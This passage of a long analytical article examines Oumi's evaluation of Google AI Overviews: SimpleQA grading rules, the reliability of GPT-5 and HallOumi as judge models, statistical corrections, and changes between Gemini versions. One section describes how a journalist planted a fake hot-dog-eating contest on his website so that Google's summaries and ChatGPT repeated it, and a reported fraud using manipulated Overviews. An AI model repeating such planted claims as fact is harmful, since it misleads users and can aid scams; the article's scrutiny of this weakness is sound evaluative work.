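Under this rule, the 91% is the share of overviews that answered the question correctly. The share without any errors must be lower. Webb counted 4,876 claims in the 1,609 overviews, or about three in each, so roughly two claims per overview were not checked for truth. If 5% of those extra claims were false, about 10% of the overviews would contain a false extra claim, and only about 82% would be free of errors. The 5% is invented, and neither Oumi nor the Times measured the real share.

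### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

OpenAI's grading instructions for SimpleQA have three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate them with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
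| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Some or all of the reference answer is missing, but nothing contradicts it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Under the instructions, misspelling a name doesn't make an answer incorrect, but numbers have to match the reference answer to the last significant figure. If the reference answer is 120k, 124k is correct, 113k is incorrect and "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

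Haas and colleagues found this too strict for some questions. When asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, one model answered 8,333, and the grader marked it incorrect because the reference answer was 8,282. The researchers then gave each numerical question a range of acceptable answers, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points. The choice of grading instructions can clearly affect a score, though the effect on AI Overviews may be smaller, since a system with search can often copy the exact figure from a page.

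Webb did not publish the instructions that Oumi gave GPT-5. OpenAI's instructions are a likely candidate, because *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the de facto standard for grading answers to questions.

Oumi published only two categories, correct and incorrect, and did not say how it counted refusals. The two categories add up to all 1,609 overviews, so Oumi must have either put any refusals into one of them, presumably incorrect, or removed them beforehand. Suppose there were 50 refusals. If Oumi counted them among the 137 incorrect overviews, only 87 overviews, or 5.4%, gave a wrong answer. If Oumi removed them, including them would lower the share of correct answers from 91% to 88.7%. The real number of refusals is probably small, since Google tries to show an overview only when it will be useful.

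Some overviews are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. The one about Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame said there was no record of it. It named no year, so it did not directly contradict the reference answer, but it implied that Ma had never been inducted.

OpenAI's instructions use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. The response that he has no children counts as incorrect, while "I don't know" counts as not attempted. "There is no record" falls between the two, so the examples could support either grade.

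Haas and colleagues found that automatic graders are inconsistent on responses claiming that the information does not exist or is hard to find. They had a model grade each response ten times, with a setting that makes its output more random. When they read the responses on which the verdicts varied most, this type recurred. For example, a model asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán replied that it could not find such a player in the major databases. In their revised instructions, they count "I cannot find any information" as not attempted.

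The Yo-Yo Ma overview is worse than that, because a reader would probably conclude that he is not in the Hall of Fame. A reader would probably also conclude that Hulk Hogan was alive from the overview that found no credible reports of his death. "Incorrect" is the better grade for both. Oumi could have separately reported the milder failures, in which an overview only states that nothing was found.

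### Can one AI grade another?

After the Times article appeared, some readers asked how an AI could draw valid conclusions about another AI. Webb called this a sensible question and acknowledged that judge models hallucinate and make reasoning errors, as Gemini does.

The objection is weaker because Oumi gave GPT-5 the reference answer, so it didn't have to rely on its own knowledge. Without that answer, it would often have had to guess. When Haas and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA Verified without search, it answered only 50.9% of the questions correctly. To grade the overview about Bob Marley's museum, it only had to detect that the overview and the reference answer gave different years, 1987 and 1986.

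People also find it hard to judge answers without a reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), two annotators looked up the facts behind 400 answers to general-knowledge questions and disagreed on 44 of them. Replacing GPT-5 with a person who researched every question would have cost far more and might not have been more accurate.

A reference answer helps only if the judge model sticks to it, and some models don't. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. A judge model that follows its instructions should then accept a response that matches the wrong answer. For a question about who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, both the reference answer and the response were "Bing Russell". The judge model rejected the response because the correct answer is Shere Khan.

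Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested thirteen judge models with OpenAI's SimpleQA instructions. On questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted 71.2% of the matching responses when the wrong answer was plausible and 26.8% when it was a random answer of the same type. GPT-5 accepted 99.6% and 98.7%, respectively.

So GPT-5 nearly always follows the reference answer, as Oumi needed, but it does so even when that answer is faulty. When the reference answer was wrong but plausible and the response was right, GPT-5 marked the response incorrect 97% of the time. Faulty reference answers in SimpleQA therefore cause almost all correct responses to those questions to be marked incorrect, which lowers the accuracy Oumi measured, as the earlier estimate of their effect assumed.

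Webb also defended the method by pointing out that the whole field, including Google, uses judge models. Haas and colleagues did use one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to grade answers on Google's SimpleQA Verified. But the wide use of judge models doesn't show that a particular one is accurate.

Using an OpenAI model to grade a Google product may also have biased the results, since earlier research found that judge models tend to favor text from their own model family. This probably made little difference, because the judge compared each overview with a short reference answer. Oumi could have tested for this bias by running a second judge model from another company and having a person read every overview on which the two disagreed.

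### How OpenAI and Oumi checked their judges

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on two. They did not formally study its accuracy. The grader did worse in their check with a third trainer, where 15 of its 56 rejections were mistakes.

The two results are compatible. The grader rejected 15 of the trainer's approximately 959 matching answers, or 1.6%. That error rate is low, but the trainer made so few mistakes that these 15 answers made up more than a quarter of all the rejections. The AI models that OpenAI tested were wrong much more often, so nearly all the rejections of their answers were correct.

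In this respect, AI Overviews resemble the trainer more than those models. If GPT-5 also rejected 1.6% of correct answers, about 23 of the 137 overviews it marked incorrect in February were correct. GPT-5 is newer and stronger than OpenAI's original grader, but it had to find the answer in a longer text.

Oumi's staff checked a sample of the correctness verdicts by hand, but Webb did not give the sample size or the result. He mentioned a sample of 25 overviews for HallOumi. If the correctness sample was the same size and the staff found no mistakes, the judge model's real error rate could still be as high as about 11%.

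Webb's account is also unclear about which model Oumi checked. He named GPT-5 as the judge in his description of the method and in his diagram, but wrote "GPT-4" in the passage about the hand check, probably by mistake. If Oumi did check an older model, the result is weak evidence about GPT-5, given how much GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in the test with wrong reference answers.

### Correcting the score for the judge's mistakes

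A standard method can correct for the judge model's errors if its error rates are known. Epidemiologists have long used this method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

The method needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct overviews that the judge model marks correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect overviews that it marks incorrect. The measured rate is made up of the correct overviews that the judge accepts and the incorrect ones that it accepts by mistake:

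measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Since Webb did not publish either number for Oumi's judge, the correction has to borrow them. With genuine reference answers and plausible wrong responses, Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 99.4% for GPT-5. For February, this gives

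(0.91 + 0.994 − 1) / (0.995 + 0.994 − 1) = 0.904 / 0.989 = 91.4%.

The correction is less than half a point. For GPT-4o, the sensitivity was 94.7% and the specificity 99.0%, and the result is quite different:

(0.91 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.90 / 0.937 = 96.1%.

With a judge like GPT-4o, more than half of the answers Oumi counted as wrong would have been right. The first result is the better guess because Oumi most likely used GPT-5, but neither pair of numbers comes from a test on AI Overviews. The test responses were single sentences. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also kept only wrong answers that all thirteen judge models had recognised as wrong, so those answers may have been easier to reject.

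Both corrections raise the score. This is typical when most answers are correct, because the judge model has many more right answers to reject by mistake than wrong ones to accept. At an accuracy of 91%, there are about ten correct overviews for every incorrect one, so the judge model's errors would have inflated Google's score only if it accepted wrong answers at more than ten times the rate at which it rejected right ones. Even if GPT-5 had accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and rejected only 0.5% of the right ones, the true rate would be 90.5%, half a point below the published figure.

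Other evidence suggests that judge models given reference answers are more often too strict than too lenient. Feng and colleagues found that one such judge wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. SimpleQA's questions are written to have only one answer, so this problem should be less common there. Using these numbers in the formula together with the separate correction for faulty reference answers would count some errors twice.

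The corrected 91.4% is the share of overviews that gave the reference answer. Also correcting for the 3% of questions that were faulty raises it to about 94%, the same as before. With GPT-4o's error rates, the two corrections together would give 99%, which is hard to believe for a system that has to answer while the user waits.

Oumi does not seem to have made any such correction, since the published 91% is 1,472 divided by 1,609. Webb also did not publish the range of uncertainty that Oumi estimated from its hand checks. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that researchers commonly report a judge model's raw scores without a correction or a margin of error.

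A correction adds uncertainty. With 1,609 overviews, the margin of error from chance is about 1.4 percentage points either way. If Oumi had checked the judge model on 100 correct overviews and it had accepted 98, the margin would grow to about 3 points under the method of Lee, Zeng and colleagues, mostly because 100 is a small sample.

The correction can also mislead when someone applies the same error rates to two different systems. Fiedler used a judge model on two AI models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models when they differ like this can make the better model look worse.

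GPT-5 judges far better than that when it has a reference answer, with a value of about 0.99. Its error rates would still matter a little if they differed between rounds, for example because Google's newer model words its answers differently. If GPT-5 accepted 98% of the correct overviews in October and 99.5% in February, a little over one point of the six-point improvement would come from the change in GPT-5's error rate.

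Oumi could have avoided most of this uncertainty with about a day's work per round. In February, GPT-5 marked 137 overviews incorrect, and a person could have read them all and counted exactly how many were in fact correct. That person could also have read 300 of the 1,472 overviews that GPT-5 accepted. If none of those 300 were wrong, the error rate among the accepted overviews would almost certainly be below about 1%.

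## Checking whether the cited pages supported the answer

For the second half of the test, Oumi used another judge model, HallOumi++, to decide whether the passages each overview linked to supported each of its claims. In February, the passages supported 67% of the claims. A much smaller share of the overviews passed, because a single unsupported claim made an overview ungrounded.

### How HallOumi works

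HallOumi++ is an advanced version of HallOumi that Oumi has not released, so most public information is about the original. Oumi made HallOumi by further training one of Meta's smaller Llama models, which has 8 billion parameters. HallOumi takes a source text, a request and the answer to that request, with the source and the answer split into numbered sentences. For each sentence of the answer, it gives a verdict of supported or unsupported, a confidence score, the relevant source sentences and a short explanation.

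AIwire's *Oumi Takes Aim at LLM Hallucinations, One Sentence at a Time* (2025) describes a language model that read several pages about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and stated that the law covers only businesses and not nonprofits. HallOumi marked this claim as unsupported with 98% confidence and pointed to line 32 of the source, according to which the law also covers nonprofits and government agencies.

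HallOumi checks claims only against the text it receives and, according to AIwire, avoids assumptions about what is generally true or likely. If a passage places a museum in Kingston and the overview places it in Jamaica, a strict checker could call the overview unsupported because the passage doesn't mention Jamaica. Oumi designed HallOumi this way for industries such as finance and healthcare, where a plausible guess can do harm. Its chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, told VentureBeat that a sentence the model flags looks correct even to the company's linguists until they read the model's explanation.

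HallOumi++ has more labels, including "inferred", "embellishment", "common knowledge" and "lie", according to Webb. The claim about Jamaica might count as inferred or as common knowledge, and few readers would object to it. Webb did not say which of these labels Oumi treated as unsupported or how many claims received each one. If Oumi treated common knowledge as unsupported, some overviews failed because of statements that few people would want to check. Oumi presumably has the counts by label, and publishing them would show how many of the unsupported claims were invented and how many were harmless additions.

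### What is known about its accuracy

Webb wrote that Oumi had "rigorously benchmarked" both models before using them but gave no scores for HallOumi++. Oumi reported a balanced accuracy of 74.8% for the original HallOumi in its April 2025 launch post. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a model labels as supported and the share of unsupported claims that it labels as unsupported. Guessing gives 50%. On the same test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 67.3% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 52.9%.

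Oumi built that test itself, after concluding that existing public tests contained nonsensical examples and wrong labels. A large Llama model labelled the 2,089 examples with some human involvement, and a linguist who checked 760 claims agreed with 94.5% of the labels. HallOumi's training data also came from a large Llama model, so the test may favor HallOumi by counting patterns it learned from that data as correct.

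No independent test of HallOumi or HallOumi++ appears to have been published, but *HalluGuard* (2025) reports scores for similar models on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled examples. MiniCheck-7B, a claim checker of about HallOumi's size, had a balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 77.2%. Claude scored about 10 points lower on Oumi's test, so HallOumi's 74.8% on that test can't be compared directly with these figures. On the collection's retrieval-augmented generation examples, which are the closest to AI Overviews, MiniCheck-7B scored 84.0% and Claude 86.1%.

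An accuracy of 75% would be too low for Oumi's purpose. The formula used to correct GPT-5's verdicts also works here, with supported claims in place of correct overviews. If HallOumi++ correctly classified 75% of supported claims and 75% of unsupported ones, a measured support rate of 67% would mean a true rate of 84%. If it correctly classified 90% of supported claims but only 60% of unsupported ones, its balanced accuracy would still be 75%, but the true rate would be 54%. Oumi's result therefore depends on HallOumi++ being much more accurate than its predecessor's published score, and the only public evidence for that is a small manual check.

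### The February results

Of the 1,609 overviews, 630 (39%) were correct and fully supported, 842 (52%) were correct but ungrounded, and 137 (9%) were incorrect. Among the correct overviews, 57% were ungrounded, close to the 56% that the Times apparently took from the matched queries.

Webb also broke down the 4,876 claims in these overviews:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in correct overviews | 63% | 29% |
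| Claims in incorrect overviews | 4% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of all claims. In the correct overviews, a little over two thirds of the claims had support, compared with about half in the incorrect ones. Some difference is unsurprising, because a good source will often not support a wrong answer.

The step from 67% of claims to 39% of overviews is mostly arithmetic. An overview had three claims on average. If each claim had a 67% chance of being supported, regardless of the others, the chance that all three were supported would be

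0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.30.

The same calculation for overviews of other lengths, and for a system with 90% of its claims supported, gives these shares of fully supported overviews:

| Claims in the overview | If 67% of claims are supported | If 90% of claims are supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 45% | 81% |
| 3 | 30% | 73% |
| 5 | 14% | 59% |
| 8 | 4% | 43% |

So a system that supported nine claims out of ten would still fail on more than half of its eight-claim overviews. Google could improve its score under this rule by writing shorter overviews, even if its links got no better.

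The actual share of fully supported overviews was at least 39%, higher than the calculated 30%, partly because some overviews are short and have few claims to support. Unsupported claims also probably tend to occur together, for instance when Google's links are poor for a whole topic. The 842 correct but ungrounded overviews contained about 1,400 unsupported claims, an average of 1.7 each.

Webb calls an overview "trustworthy" only if it is correct and fully supported. Most readers would apply a looser standard because they usually want only the answer, but Webb's is about right for an editor who wants to copy the whole overview into an article.

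The share of correct overviews whose links supported the answer itself would be more useful to ordinary readers, and would also address Koukoumidis's question about how anyone can know that a true answer is true. Oumi didn't publish this figure, although HallOumi++ had labelled every claim and someone would only have had to mark which claim contained the answer. The share must be at least 43%, because 43% of the correct overviews were fully supported. If the answers were supported as often as other claims, it would be about 68%. It may well be higher, because Google looks for pages that answer the question, not pages about the extra details.

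### Passages, whole pages and hidden sources

Oumi gave HallOumi++ only the linked passages, page titles and web addresses, not the full pages, assuming that Gemini had worked from the same material. Webb called this the biggest methodological problem, because Gemini may also have used other text on those pages, or sources that Google doesn't show.

If the local history page in the invented Harrow Bridge example did give the cost, but three paragraphs below the linked passage, HallOumi++ would still label the claim about the cost as unsupported. Gemini might have taken the figure from that later paragraph, and a reader who scrolled down would find it.

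Webb used this measure to count hallucinations, which he defined as claims that a model's input does not support. Counting those requires knowing Gemini's input, so the 33% of claims without support is not a reliable hallucination rate. It could easily include many claims that Gemini copied accurately from text Oumi never saw.

Readers who want to verify an overview can search the whole linked page, though this takes more effort than checking a highlighted passage. A claim that rests on a hidden source is as hard for them to check as an invented one. For these readers, Oumi's figure is too pessimistic only to the extent that the missing support was elsewhere on the linked pages. Xu and colleagues, who did compare overviews with the whole pages, found 11% of claims unsupported, though in answers to different questions.

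Oumi could have measured this effect directly. Its program had already downloaded the text of the linked pages to find the passages, so HallOumi++ could have rechecked the roughly 1,600 unsupported claims against the full text. If half of them had proved supported, the share of supported claims would have risen from 67% to about 83%.

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that AI tools sometimes link to pages that do not contain the information. The interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, had also found it hard to trace statements in Google's summaries to the linked pages. Neither estimated how often this happens.

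### The hand check of 25 overviews

Webb reported that a person checked HallOumi's verdicts on 25 accurate overviews and found 0% false positives and about 3% false negatives. He did not define these terms, but in hallucination detection, a false positive is usually a supported claim that the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is an unsupported claim that it misses. The percentages must refer to claims, since 3% of 25 overviews is less than one.

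At three claims each, 25 overviews contain about 75 claims. Roughly 50 of these would have been supported and 25 unsupported, perhaps a few more. Such small numbers leave a lot of room for error:

- If HallOumi++ wrongly flagged none of 50 supported claims, its real rate of false alarms could still be as high as 6%.
- If it missed one of 33 unsupported claims, which is 3%, its real rate of misses could be as high as 14%.

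These are upper limits at the 95% confidence level. With 6% false alarms and no misses, the true share of supported claims in February would be 71% instead of 67%. With 14% misses and no false alarms, it would be 62%. In both cases, at least 29% of the claims would lack support in the linked passages, so the main finding does not depend on the exact error rates.

The share of trustworthy overviews is more sensitive to wrong verdicts, because a single one can change the result for a whole overview. At a false alarm rate of 6%, a fully supported overview with three claims would pass 83% of the time. The 630 that passed would then imply about 760 trustworthy overviews, or 47% of the total. At a miss rate of 14%, some of the 630 should have failed, and the share could be as low as 31%. The published 39% could be off by about 8 points in either direction.

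Even this range may be too narrow. Claims from the same overview share the same sources, so 75 claims from 25 overviews are less informative than 75 claims from 75 overviews. The checker may also have seen HallOumi's explanations first, though Webb did not say. If Oumi's linguists often change their minds when they read those explanations, as Koukoumidis said, a checker who reads them will agree with the model more often than one who doesn't.

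Oumi could have run a stronger check by asking two people outside the company to label 300 claims, each from a different overview, without seeing the model's verdicts. About 200 of the claims would probably have been supported. If HallOumi++ had flagged none of those, its false-alarm rate would almost certainly have been below 1.5%. Disagreements between the two labelers would also have shown how often it is unclear whether a page supports a claim.

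### Facebook, Reddit and the Bob Marley Museum

Oumi also counted how often the overviews cited each website. According to the Times article in the Miami Herald, Facebook was the second most cited of 5,380 sources and Reddit the fourth. Accurate overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time, compared with 7% for inaccurate ones. The newspaper presented the poor links in the Bob Marley overview as part of this pattern.

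The difference between 5% and 7% is small. If the percentages refer to February's overviews, which the article does not make clear, about 74 of the 1,472 correct overviews and about 10 of the 137 incorrect ones cited Facebook. At a rate of 5%, about 7 of the incorrect ones would have cited it, and chance alone would often produce a difference of three overviews. By the same figures, about 88% of the overviews that cited Facebook were correct, compared with 91% of all overviews.

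Even a larger gap would not show that Facebook causes errors. Google probably cites Facebook more often when a question concerns a small museum or a local band with few other pages about it. Such questions are harder to answer whichever pages Google uses. An overview may also link to Facebook for a side detail and take its answer from somewhere else. To find out whether Facebook was the source of the errors, Oumi would have had to check whether the wrong answers appeared in the Facebook passages for the ten or so incorrect overviews that cited Facebook, which would have taken about an hour.

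How faithfully Gemini uses its sources also matters. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources is largely independent of the share of its claims that those sources support. Citing better websites would therefore not necessarily make overviews better supported.

In the Bob Marley example, the Facebook link can't have been the source of the mistake. Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* had reported the museum's opening the day after it took place in 1986, but Google's answer was 1987. The three links differed in how far they supported that year:

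| Linked page | What the Times found there | Support for 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook page of Cedella Marley, the singer's daughter | Photos from a visit to the museum, but no opening date | None |
| *Adventures From Elle*, a travel blog | Inexact information about the opening | Unclear |
| Wikipedia article on the museum | Both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year | Yes, but the article contradicts itself |

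The wrong year could have come from Wikipedia, or possibly from the blog, whose wording the newspaper did not quote. Wikipedia is normally the most reputable of the three sources, so ranking websites by reputation would not have prevented this error.

The example also shows a weakness of checking only the linked passages. If Google's link led to the sentence in the Wikipedia article with the year 1987, HallOumi++ would have checked only that sentence and labelled the answer as supported. A person reading the whole article could have noticed the other year. Checking only passages would then make the overview look better supported than it is, whereas in the Harrow Bridge example it makes the overview look less supported. The Harrow Bridge situation is probably more common, since a page is more likely to contain extra details than to contradict itself.

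The overview that found no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction was wrong in a different way, because it linked to a website that lists him. If the linked passage included his name, HallOumi++ should have labelled the claim unsupported.

A wrong answer that the cited pages support probably came from a bad source, while an unsupported one suggests that Gemini misread its material or added something of its own. Webb found that about half of the claims in the incorrect overviews were supported, but he didn't separate the wrong answers from the side details, so his figures don't show which kind of error was more common.

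### When the source itself is false

Cited pages can fully support a false answer if someone has planted the information in them. The best-known example is a hot-dog-eating contest that Germain made up. The Times retold this example, but it was not part of Oumi's test.

Germain had heard from Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, that anyone could get Google's summaries to call them a world expert by claiming it in a blog post. To test this, he published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It described a fictional South Dakota International Hot Dog Eating Championship and ranked ten competitors, with Germain first. Some were real reporters who had agreed to join the joke, and others were invented. Within a day, Google's summary named Germain as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited his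 victory in South Dakota. ChatGPT also repeated the story.

HallOumi would have labelled the victory as supported, because the linked page does report it. The model would be working as intended, since its task is to check a text against a source, not to check the source itself. Oumi recommends HallOumi for situations "where a known source of truth is available". A company's own contracts or a hospital's guidelines may fit that description, but web pages picked by a search engine often don't.

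In Oumi's test, only the comparison with a reference answer could catch this kind of error. That comparison is possible for questions like those in SimpleQA, whose answers people had looked up beforehand. But nobody has a reference answer for which journalist is best at eating hot dogs, or for most questions about which product to buy.

Repetition can make a false claim look better supported. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing her own article, but the AI tool still named Germain. Germain told Scientific American that this was probably because so many pages now mentioned his victory. One of them was his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false.

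Google spokesman Ned Adriance told the Times that the company's AI search features use the same protections that keep most spam out of ordinary results, and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That description fits a search for hot-dog-eating journalists, and a false claim is easier to plant on a subject that no other page covers. But Germain also found summaries that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product, and others that took financial advice from sponsored articles.

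Later in the year, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported on a criminal case in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*. The FBI alleged that an Oregon man had used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. Looking up a new acquaintance on Google is a sensible precaution that many people would take, but here it allegedly helped the fraud.

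Opening the links still offers some protection against planted information. Anyone who followed the link in the hot-dog overview would have seen that the evidence for Germain's victory was an article on Germain's own website.

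## Comparing October with February and linking the change to Gemini

The Times and Oumi published different comparisons of the two rounds. The Times article, as carried by the Miami Herald, reported that 85% of overviews were correct in October and 91% in February. Each figure covers the overviews Oumi could grade in that round, so the two sets of questions are partly different. Webb compared only the 158 queries that were usable in both rounds. On those, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

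Webb gave only percentages, but with 158 overviews few whole numbers fit them. The likely counts are in brackets.

| Matched queries | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% (82) | 38% (60) |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% (58 or 59) | 56% (88 or 89) |
| Incorrect | 11% (17 or 18) | 6% (9 or 10) |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both comparisons (6 and 5 points). The matched queries may provide the only published comparison of how often sources supported the answers, because the newspaper's figures on ungrounded answers also seem to come from those queries.

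### What 37% and 56% are shares of

The Times called its 37% and 56% shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's diagram they are shares of all 158 overviews. If they are the same results, the shares of correct answers are

37 / 89 = 42% in October and 56 / 94 = 60% in February.

This is an inference from the published numbers, since neither the Times nor Webb explained how the two sets of figures relate. The main evidence is that both percentages match exactly. The larger February set also fits the newspaper's description slightly less well than expected, because 842 of its 1,472 correct overviews, or about 57%, were ungrounded. The Times may still have used an earlier version of that larger set, and its 37% for October may be a separate result that happens to equal Webb's.

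The choice of total matters because the ungrounded share of all overviews can rise even if the links get no worse. Suppose an overview gives a wrong answer in October and the right one in February, and both times its links fail to support some side detail. It moves from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. The middle row grew by about 30 overviews, while incorrect overviews fell by about 8 and fully supported ones by 22, so roughly a quarter of the growth reflects better answers.

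Dividing by the correct answers largely removes this effect, but the increase is still 18 points. The newspaper's statement that more than half of the accurate responses in February were ungrounded is true under any of these calculations.

### Why the same questions make a fairer comparison

Overall accuracy can rise without any answer getting better. Suppose Google shows overviews for 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 85%. A few months later, Google has become more cautious and shows overviews for only 100 of the hard questions. Its accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged, but its overall accuracy is now about 91%.

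The numbers are invented to match the newspaper's, but the mix of questions in Oumi's test may well have changed. In February, 37% of the questions passed Oumi's filters, while in October probably no more than about 425, or 10%, did. If so, most of the February questions were new to the comparison and could have been easier or harder than the October ones.

If Oumi instead calculated the 85% before applying its rule about links, the comparison would be flawed because the 85% would include overviews with unusable links, which are probably less accurate, while the 91% would exclude them.

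Comparing the same questions removes both problems, but the 158 questions aren't typical. Google did better on them than on the rest, by 4 points in October and 3 in February, perhaps because it tends to produce an overview with clean links when good sources are plentiful. These questions are therefore a better guide to how much Google's accuracy changed than to how accurate it was.

### How much of the change could be chance

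If all 4,326 searches had produced a graded overview, chance would be very unlikely to explain the 6-point improvement, which would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points at the 95% confidence level. The margin would be about 1.1 points for October's 85% and 0.9 points for February's 91%.

With 1,609 overviews in February and an estimated 425 in October, the improvement is 6 points, give or take 3.7. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, unless October's total was much smaller. The margin of error doesn't account for any change in the mix of questions.

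The matched queries avoid that problem, but there are few of them. The margin of error is about 5 points for October's 89% and 4 for February's 94%. If the two months were treated as separate samples, the improvement would be 5 points, give or take 6, so the true change could easily be zero.

Treating the two rounds as separate samples wastes information, however, because each question appears in both. Statisticians use a paired test for such data, in this case McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that Google got right in one round and wrong in the other. If Google's underlying accuracy had not changed, a switch from wrong to right would be as likely as one from right to wrong. The test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

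The number of correct overviews rose by about 8. Many combinations of switches produce that result, and they lead to different conclusions:

| Right in October, wrong in February | Wrong in October, right in February | Probability by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 4% |
| 4 | 12 | 8% |
| 10 | 18 | 18% |

In the first row, all eight switches go the same way, which is as unlikely as getting the same side on eight coin tosses in a row. In the last row, Google corrected all 18 of its October mistakes but made 10 new ones, and an imbalance of that size is fairly common by chance.

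Webb did not publish how many answers switched between right and wrong, so nobody outside Oumi can run the test. Researchers usually want a probability below 5%. With a net rise of 8 correct overviews, the result would not meet that threshold if at least 3 of the roughly 140 overviews that were right in October were wrong in February. That seems likely, given how often Kirsten and colleagues saw answers switch within five minutes, even allowing for their unusually uncertain questions.

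Oumi could probably get a much clearer result from data it already has. Grading an answer's accuracy doesn't require its links, so Oumi could compare every question that produced an overview in both rounds. If there were 1,000 such questions and the improvement was again 5 points, then even if 60 answers had gone from right to wrong and 110 from wrong to right, an imbalance that large would occur by chance well under 0.1% of the time. This depends on whether Oumi kept the text of the overviews it discarded, because Google has since changed the system and Oumi can't run the October round again.

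The drop in support is much harder to attribute to chance. The number of correct and fully supported overviews fell by 22, from 82 to 60. Even if a question's result in October had no bearing on its result in February, about 51 overviews would have lost that status and 29 gained it, and chance would produce such an imbalance only about 2% of the time. A question with good sources in October probably still had good sources in February, so there were probably fewer random switches, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

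The larger of the two changes is therefore also the better established, even though it is based on only 158 questions. The improvement in accuracy is probably real too, because two comparisons with different weaknesses give almost the same result. A change in the questions could have affected one comparison, and chance could have affected the other.

Both conclusions assume that the judge models applied the same standards in October and February. Webb did not say whether Oumi, which was developing HallOumi++, used the same version of it in both rounds. If the February version was stricter, that would explain some of the drop in support. Oumi could check this quickly by running one version on both sets of 158 overviews.

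### Which Gemini models wrote the overviews

Webb and the Times both described the comparison as between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. It is somewhat more complicated than that because, according to Google's announcements, the company has often introduced a new model for some users or some questions first.

In March 2025 Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* announced Gemini 2.0 for AI Overviews in the United States, meant for harder questions, starting with coding, advanced mathematics and searches that combine text with images. Two months later, Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* (2025) said that Gemini 2.5 was coming to AI Overviews in the US that week. October's "Gemini 2" was therefore probably Gemini 2.5, at least if Oumi searched from the US. Despite its headline comparison, the newspaper says only that Gemini 2 answered "the most complex questions" at the time.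 SimpleQA's questions are obscure but simple in form, so Google may have used a faster or older model for some of them.

Google introduced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. In *Google Search with Gemini 3*, Google's head of Search, Reid (2025), wrote that in the coming weeks Google would route paying US subscribers' most challenging questions in AI Mode and AI Overviews to the new model and leave simpler ones to faster models.

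Sources disagree about when the routing reached AI Overviews. Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* dates it to November. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026) says that Google edited its November post to mention only AI Mode, and that AI Overviews followed on 16 January. The later date is more convincing, because Google's Robby Stein announced the change as an update and said that AI Mode already had routing. Both dates fall between Oumi's October and February rounds.

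The change most relevant to the test came on 27 January 2026, according to Li in *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer*. That day, Google announced in *Just ask anything* that Gemini 3 was the default model for AI Overviews worldwide. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) took this to mean most overviews, not all. Oumi's second round of testing followed within weeks.

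Google has changed its search models since then. In May 2026, it made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in AI Mode, but its announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, did not include a new model for AI Overviews. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that on 12 November Google also began using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest AI Overview questions. By 3 December, paying subscribers could use a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, in AI Mode, according to *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026).

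| Date | Event |
|---|---|
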